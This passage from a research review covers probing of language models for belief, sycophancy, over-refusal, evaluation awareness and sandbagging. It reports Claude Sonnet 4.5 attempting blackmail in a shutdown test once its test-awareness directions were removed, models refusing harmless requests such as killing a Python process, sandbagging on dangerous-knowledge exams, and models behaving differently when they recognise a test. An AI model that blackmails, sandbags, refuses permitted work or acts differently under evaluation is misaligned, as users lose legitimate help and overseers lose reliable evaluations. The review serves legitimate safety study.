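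Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When they later told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen. The same request almost always made it drop its role in MASK scenarios. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which counts against the possibility that it was only following instructions.

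Smith and colleagues use "belief" to mean a state that we attribute to a system because doing so helps us predict its behaviour. A model could have a belief in this sense without any internal representation that a probe could find. It is also harder to attribute beliefs to models than to animals. If we know that a dog wants food, we can infer where it thinks the food is from where it goes. We are often unsure of both a model's goal and its belief, and a chatbot's statements are usually its only actions. A model that can also take other actions, such as writing and running code, might provide better evidence if it stated one answer but acted on another.

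### Where a user's opinion displaces the answer

Models often abandon a correct answer when a user states a wrong one, a tendency called sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) is one of the studies that traced this tendency through a model's layers. Its title suggests that the model reaches the true answer before the user's opinion displaces it, but newer evidence suggests that the opinion can take effect first.

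Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B four-option science questions, with and without a user opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept the questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion but incorrectly with it. The logit lens at the last token showed no clear preference among the four options up to layer 16 of 32. After that, the correct answer rose sharply in runs without the opinion, as did the user's answer in runs with it.

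Because the logit lens can miss information that isn't yet in the form of an answer, the researchers also patched the last token's activations from the neutral run into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time. Patching began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. When they swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion, as a control, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. So the opinion affects the last token about five layers before the model selects an answer.

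A small group of attention heads before layer 17 carries the user's opinion. Probes on these heads could recover the user's answer but little information about the correct one. Probes on the later heads that select an answer could recover the correct answer in neutral runs and the user's answer in runs with an opinion. Disabling a few of the earlier heads removed most of the model's agreement with the user and barely affected accuracy on neutral questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

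These results fit poorly with the idea that the model selects the right answer at the last token and then overrides it. The model could still represent the right answer elsewhere, since Chen and colleagues did not probe the option tokens, where Dingeto found signs of recognition. The result extends beyond multiple-choice questions. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the model answered open questions, and also when the user described the wrong answer without naming it.

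Chen and colleagues also qualify Pandey's finding that sycophancy and lying share attention heads. They think those heads probably respond to truth rather than to the user's opinion, because Pandey compared correct opinions with incorrect ones.

The mechanism changed when the user only expressed doubt, for example by asking "Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same. Several of the others carried the correct answer after the user's challenge, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. This is closer to concealment, but the heads may be suppressing whatever the model said last, which was correct in every case the researchers selected. Repeating the experiment with wrong first answers would show whether the heads suppress an answer because it is correct.

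Models that write out their reasoning may settle on the user's view gradually. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes on the prompt were only 55% to 68% accurate at predicting whether such models would agree with the user. Accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points during the reasoning. For one model, Falcon-H1R, classifiers that used only the text were more accurate than the probes, so the activations may have added nothing beyond the text.

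### Guessing an author's gender

In the sycophancy experiments, the researchers knew which answer the model gave on its own, but an informal 2026 experiment relied on a probe instead. The experimenters asked Qwen 2.5 32B to work out the gender of a blog post's author and commit to an answer. They sampled 16 answers per post and selected 34 that were wrong but persuasively argued. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the reasoning began, identified the author's true gender in about 25 of these 34 cases (74%). Guessing with even odds would do that well about once in 220 attempts.

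The activations therefore probably contained information about the author's gender. But the experimenters trained the probe on the authors' real genders, so, like the probes for refused numbers, it could have worked by combining other information, here the post's topics and word choice, even if the model never inferred the author's gender. Comparing the probe with a classifier that used only the text, as Kazei did for other probes, would show how much the model's processing had added.

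Another problem is that the probe reads activations at the last token of the prompt, which is the same for all 16 answers to a post. Those activations are identical whether the model goes on to answer "male" or "female", so the probe can't distinguish an answer that contradicts the model's belief from one that agrees with it. A reading taken just before the final answer would be more relevant, because the reasoning might have changed the model's estimate.

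The experimenters also trained the model on its wrong answers to see whether it would become more dishonest elsewhere. If it represented them as lies, we might expect this training to encourage other lies. In most versions of the experiment, training on wrong answers had nearly the same effects as training on right ones. Training on the persuasive wrong answers moved the model's responses about censored Chinese events somewhat closer to the official account, but had no effect on its MASK results. This is weak evidence that the model did not represent its wrong answers as lies.

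### A misplaced threshold

Probes often outperform a model's own answers, but the model may not be withholding what it knows. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this gap in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used "deception" for cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, without implying intention. These cases were rare in two of their three datasets. More often, either the probe or the model was unsure, or each did better on different questions.

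"Deception" was common only in CREAK, a set of true and false claims. GPT-J got 50.4% of these right, while the probe got 71.0%. A model that called nearly every claim true would also score about 50% and often disagree confidently with a good probe. A recent experiment shows how a model can do this even when its output probabilities contain most of the information needed to answer correctly.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so it got half of them right. Yet a probe on its activations ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96.4% of the time.

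Before a model picks a word, it gives each candidate a score, called a logit. When it has to choose between the two words, it answers "YES" if

m = score for "YES" − score for "NO"

is above zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, m was always positive, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions. Suppose m is 3.6 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for an invalid one. The model answers "YES" to both, although its scores favour the valid one. If the threshold were about 2.9 instead of zero, it would get both right. Villuri and colleagues fitted such a threshold on some logical structures and tested it on others, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

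| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when answering freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Probability of ranking a valid conclusion higher, using m | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Same probability, using a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Correct with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Most of what the probe detected was therefore already in the model's output scores. Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the fitted threshold, raising Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to about 82%. The base model was also biased towards "YES", so training it as an assistant did not create the bias. The 8B model's lower free-response score had a different cause, since 113 of its responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

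Part of the signal came from the conclusions themselves. A probe on prompts without the premises still scored 0.817, probably because some invalid conclusions sounded implausible. When the valid and invalid versions used the same words in different roles, that probe's score fell to 0.592, while a probe on the full prompt scored 0.915. So the model extracted some information about validity from the premises.

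A misplaced threshold may also explain part of LLaMA-2's tendency to answer "False" regardless of the statement, which complicated the experiments on lying. Researchers can check for a misplaced threshold by comparing a probe with the output scores before they conclude that a model is withholding an answer. This check works best for questions with a few fixed answers and is harder to apply to an open question about Xinjiang, where the true and false accounts can differ in many words.

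The threshold also doesn't account for every error. Qwen3-4B had a well-placed threshold but still got 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong. A probe trained on other logical structures gave the right verdict for 63.4% of those 82. The model's activations contained some information that its answers didn't reflect, but Villuri and colleagues did not test whether the model used it.

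## What refusals and false answers show about context awareness

Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to every question about valid conclusions, whatever the context. Other models answer a question truthfully in one context but refuse to answer it or give a false answer in another. These models must be responding to some difference between the contexts, though not necessarily to what the difference means.

### What a change of behaviour shows

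A model computes the probability of each response from its activations. If those probabilities differ between two prompts, the activations must differ too. One true answer and one false answer aren't enough to show that the probabilities differ, because a model can give both to the same prompt.

We can work out how well the activations must separate the contexts. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of questions right in one context and a smaller share *b* in another. An observer sees one response, knows whether it is right, and has to guess which of the two equally likely contexts it came from. By choosing the first context whenever the response is right, the observer will guess correctly with probability

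1/2 + (a − b)/2

Dingeto's evasive version of Gemma-2-9B got 71% of questions right with a trigger in the prompt and 11% without it. If half the prompts contain the trigger, guessing that it was present whenever the answer is right, and absent otherwise, would be correct 80% of the time. The model's activations must separate the two contexts at least this well.

A model could meet this requirement by detecting one string of characters. A password-locked model only has to check whether the password is present, and a keyword such as "kill" might be enough to cause a refusal. This is cue detection, in which a model responds to a surface feature without representing what it signifies. Context awareness means representing facts about the situation, for example that a request is harmful, that a user wants a lie, or that a test is under way.

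A model can have the true answer without recognising the context, and the reverse:

| | Recognises the relevant context | Doesn't, or needn't, recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the true answer | Llama-3.1-8B, told to lie about Australia's capital: "Canberra" was readable, and the model attended to the instruction to lie | Password-locked Gemma-2-9B: the right option was readable, but the model only had to detect a missing password |
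| Lacks the true answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked which sport Michael Batkin plays: it treated the name as unfamiliar and declined | Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy: it treated the answer as known and named a paper he didn't write |

For the two questions to Claude, the relevant context is whether the model has the answer. The entry for password-locked Gemma is the least certain. Training didn't require this model to represent that it is being tested, but nobody has shown that it doesn't.

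Researchers can try to separate context awareness from cue detection by changing the prompt. A model that recognises the context should respond the same way when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, and differently when the meaning changes but a cue stays. Researchers can also alter the model's representation of the context, without altering its representation of the answer, and check whether the response changes.

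### Refusing harmless requests

XSTest, a set of prompts for finding unnecessary refusals, includes the question "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows a model declining to answer and adding that it is important to terminate processes "in a safe and responsible manner". The explanation refers to processes rather than people, so the model may well have represented what the user meant and refused anyway.

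The cue can also be separate from the question. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the base model Olmo-3-7B answered the Python question in all eight attempts, but adding a short token cue could make it refuse.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) measures how often this happens, in an experiment that varied harm and alarming wording separately:

| Share of requests refused | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
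|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests | 59% | 8% |

Alarming words raised refusals of harmless requests by 51 percentage points. The model refused 100% of harmful requests with or without such words, so they were not necessary there, although a small effect could not have shown up at that rate. A probe for harm scored the harmful requests 0.98 in both wordings, but the harmless ones only 0.23 with alarming words and 0.04 without. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless. A refusal may therefore come from recognising harm or from detecting a cue such as an alarming word.

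*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method in which a language model removes whatever makes a request harmful and keeps the rest. The researchers use the rewritten request only if GPT-4o answers it. A model that refuses such a request is probably responding to the harmless parts kept from the original.

Translation keeps a request's meaning but changes nearly all its words. In the models that Aziz and colleagues tested, activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones in most languages, so the models can't have been relying only on a list of English keywords.

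### Telling a test from real use

Recognising a test is harder than recognising a harmful request, because a model has to infer the purpose of a conversation from its content. Needham and colleagues tested this ability in 2025 by asking nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

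The highest AUROC was 0.83, meaning that the model rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Chance would give 50%. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, puts the human AUROC at about 0.92. On transcripts of models carrying out tasks as agents rather than just chatting, the best AUROC was 0.95.

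Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 746 transcripts and 12 newer models. They used 20 versions of the question, including four from Needham and colleagues, and chose up to five for each model. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company.

These scores don't mean that a model has a settled view about whether a conversation is a test. On two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of transcripts as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin.

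Style also affected the ratings. In a separate experiment, all six models rated real conversations as least test-like when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's replies, although the writer's identity had no bearing on whether the conversations were real. It explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

Classifying a transcript on request also differs from recognising a test unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from MASK, the honesty test, and had GPT-5.4 check the outputs for any sign that the model recognised an evaluation. For every model, at least 93.9% of outputs contained no such sign. Yet probes on the activations could separate MASK prompts from real users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

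Heidari and colleagues describe this as a gap between what models represent and what they express. But the probes' scores barely predicted which outputs mentioned a test. The correlation was always below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was weaker than the correlation for random directions. The models may have recognised the tests without mentioning them, or the probes may have detected something else, since MASK prompts differ from ordinary requests in many ways.

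Developers report much higher rates for some of their most capable models in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. According to Li and colleagues, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model's rate of mentioning that it was in an evaluation rose from 20% to 80% during training. They cite the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview to support the point that a model may recognise an evaluation without mentioning it. They also cite the Claude Opus 4.7 card from the same month, which describes experiments where changing internal directions related to this awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour.

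Heidari and colleagues cite another case from a 2026 Anthropic document. An outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in an evaluation so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Whether probes detect a test or its format

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is, which is one reason to look at its activations instead. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The probe they chose for most of their experiments, at layer 23 of 80, had an AUROC of 0.816. Classifiers that used only the prompt's length or number of special characters scored below 0.6, so these two features alone don't explain the probe's performance.

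*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar probes to models with 270 million to 70 billion weights and reports that the signal grows predictably with size. But tests usually look different from ordinary requests. Many offer lettered options, for example, and length and special characters would not fully capture that difference.

To find out how much this matters, Devbunova had a language model rewrite real users' requests in the format of standard test questions. A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained to separate test questions from ordinary requests, classified nearly all the rewritten requests as evaluations. Devbunova then trained another probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats:

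| Share classified as evaluation | Standard probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test set | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real users' requests in test format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect on the standard probe, so the probe was responding to format rather than style. Devbunova concludes that standard probes are poor evidence of evaluation awareness, but that a probe can learn the real context once format no longer reveals it.

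The second conclusion is doubtful. A single opening line of dialogue gives a reader little reason to suspect a test, yet the new probe classified every such line as an evaluation. Its training and test prompts came from the same datasets, so it may have learned to recognise those datasets, for example by their subject matter. A person might make the same mistakes as the standard probe, because a request rewritten as a question with four options looks like a test.

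Probes also differ in which prompts they classify as tests. The probe used by Nguyen and colleagues flagged all the prompts from one insider-trading scenario and 94% of those in a sandbagging dataset, while Devbunova's probes flagged none of 920 prompts from two sets of harmful requests. The models and prompts differed, but the results suggest that what a probe detects depends heavily on its training examples.

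*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test the models' own judgements. On ordinary transcripts, 24 of 37 open models did better than chance, and the best scored an AUROC of 0.714. When format no longer matched context, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, so it had probably relied almost entirely on format.

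Nayan and colleagues also reworded questions that ask whether a piece of text comes from testing or real use. After one rewrite, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. Probes trained on the original questions still separated testing from real use almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers infer that the rewording disrupted the model's answers but not its representation of the context. However, rewording doesn't change a text's subject, so the probes may have separated the questions by subject instead.

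Different measures of evaluation awareness were mostly unrelated across models, with only one of 15 correlations significant. A model that classifies transcripts well may therefore do poorly on other measures.

### Reading unspoken words

A probe can find only the distinction that its training examples define. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which avoids this limit by ranking every token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens also corrects for the mismatch between layers that makes the logit lens unreliable early in the model.

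The method has three steps:

1. For a vector hₗ at layer ℓ, compute how a small change to it would change the final-layer vectors at the same token and at later ones. These effects form a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many token positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix Jₗ, which keeps the general effects of the layer and averages out those specific to one text.
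3. To read a new activation, multiply it by Jₗ, then normalise it and apply the model's output matrix W:

word scores = W · norm(Jₗhₗ)

The highest-ranked words are those the activation tends to make the model more likely to output, immediately or later. If Jₗ left every vector unchanged, this method would be the logit lens.

In an example from Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The lens had therefore detected an intermediate step that the model used. However, the lens reads only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly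 the first third of the layers.

The researchers also used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail test. The model handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

These words suggest that the model represented the situation as invented, but they aren't specific to tests. The lens also showed "fake" when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results and when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug. A model could represent a story as fictional without representing itself as being evaluated.

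To measure this more systematically in Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers compared the lens's scores for "fictional" and "simulation" with its scores for 100 unrelated words. Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher than real coding sessions and 10 scored higher than real conversations. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 sets of tests to look like real use but kept the tasks the same, the average score fell in all 11 sets, and the drop was significant in eight.

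This result shows that the score depends partly on surface signs, but it doesn't show that the model only detects cues. An implausible company name is evidence of a test, so a model that understood its situation would also become less confident once such signs were gone. The word "kill", by contrast, is no evidence that stopping a program is dangerous.

### Changing the context and changing the answer

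To find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 used its representation of the blackmail scenario as fake, the researchers removed the directions for nearly 30 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "testing". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%), up from none.

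Some of the fall in statements about a test is expected, because the removed directions promote words the model would use to make them. The blackmail attempts are stronger evidence that the representation affected the model's behaviour. Removing a similar number of unrelated directions would show how much of the change came from general disruption. In most runs the model still declined to blackmail, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising an artificial situation.

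Recognising a test doesn't have the same effect in every model. Nayan and colleagues computed a direction from evaluation-like and deployment-like prompts and added it to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at three layers. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. Random directions had no such effect. Llama may treat a test as a setting where harmful content does no damage.

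Researchers can change a model's representation of its context during a multiple-choice exam and see whether correct answers return. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their evaluation-awareness probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence to the prompt indicating that the model was in real use recovered 83%, which would bring its accuracy to about 51%.

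The model may have sandbagged because of the instruction, whether or not it represented a test. In that case, the added sentence may have worked as a new instruction. Steering with single features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so an improvement after steering is weak evidence that the model used the concept in the feature's label.

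Tan and colleagues restored normal behaviour in sandbagging models by changing the state that made them sandbag. Devbunova reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in evaluations and found a direction whose removal suppressed this behaviour. Both results show that a model can use a representation of its context. But researchers had made the models behave this way, and the direction that Tan and colleagues changed may represent a tendency to sandbag rather than the presence of a test.

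The workspace researchers also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the context and changing the answer. They wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. They then asked Claude to name either the country or one that the sentence was *not* describing. They used 63 sentences for which Claude could do both.

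The model could still name the implied answer after researchers removed its direction from the earlier of two groups of layers. But when asked to name something else, the model was about five times as likely to output the implied answer by mistake. Removing the direction for a different answer in the same category had a much smaller effect. Removing the implied answer's direction from the later group of layers made the model less likely to output that answer under either instruction.

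The model therefore used an internal trace of the right answer to avoid giving it. This test is close to one that Huan and colleagues did not run on "Canberra", but naming a different country on request isn't lying. The instruction also told the model to avoid the specific answer that the sentence implied. A model told to lie might instead retrieve a familiar falsehood.

### Judging a refusal or a low score

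Even if a model refuses because it recognises harm, its refusal doesn't show that it recognises a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different claims about the context. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and to 13.2% when it said a grader would assess the response. The two claims describe different contexts but reduced compliance by nearly the same amount, so the drop can't show which context a model represented. The models may just have responded to the more serious tone.

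To interpret a low test score, auditors need to compare results across subjects as well as contexts. Suppose a model gets 40% right on an exam about dangerous biology, but 60% when auditors rewrite the questions to look like real use. The model may have sandbagged on the exam, or the rewriting may have made the questions easier. To tell which, auditors could rewrite an exam on a harmless subject in the same way. If the model's score on that exam also rises by 20 points, the new wording is the more likely explanation.

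If only the biology score rises, the model is probably responding to a combination of subject and format. It may have recognised a test of dangerous knowledge and sandbagged, or it may have learned to lower its score when it detects that combination. To help distinguish these explanations, the auditors could alter its representation of being in a test while it takes the original exams. If the biology score rises and the harmless score stays the same, that would be good evidence that the model had used its recognition of the test to sandbag. The auditors would still have to read the activations from the unaltered run to learn whether the model had represented the right answers when it gave wrong ones.
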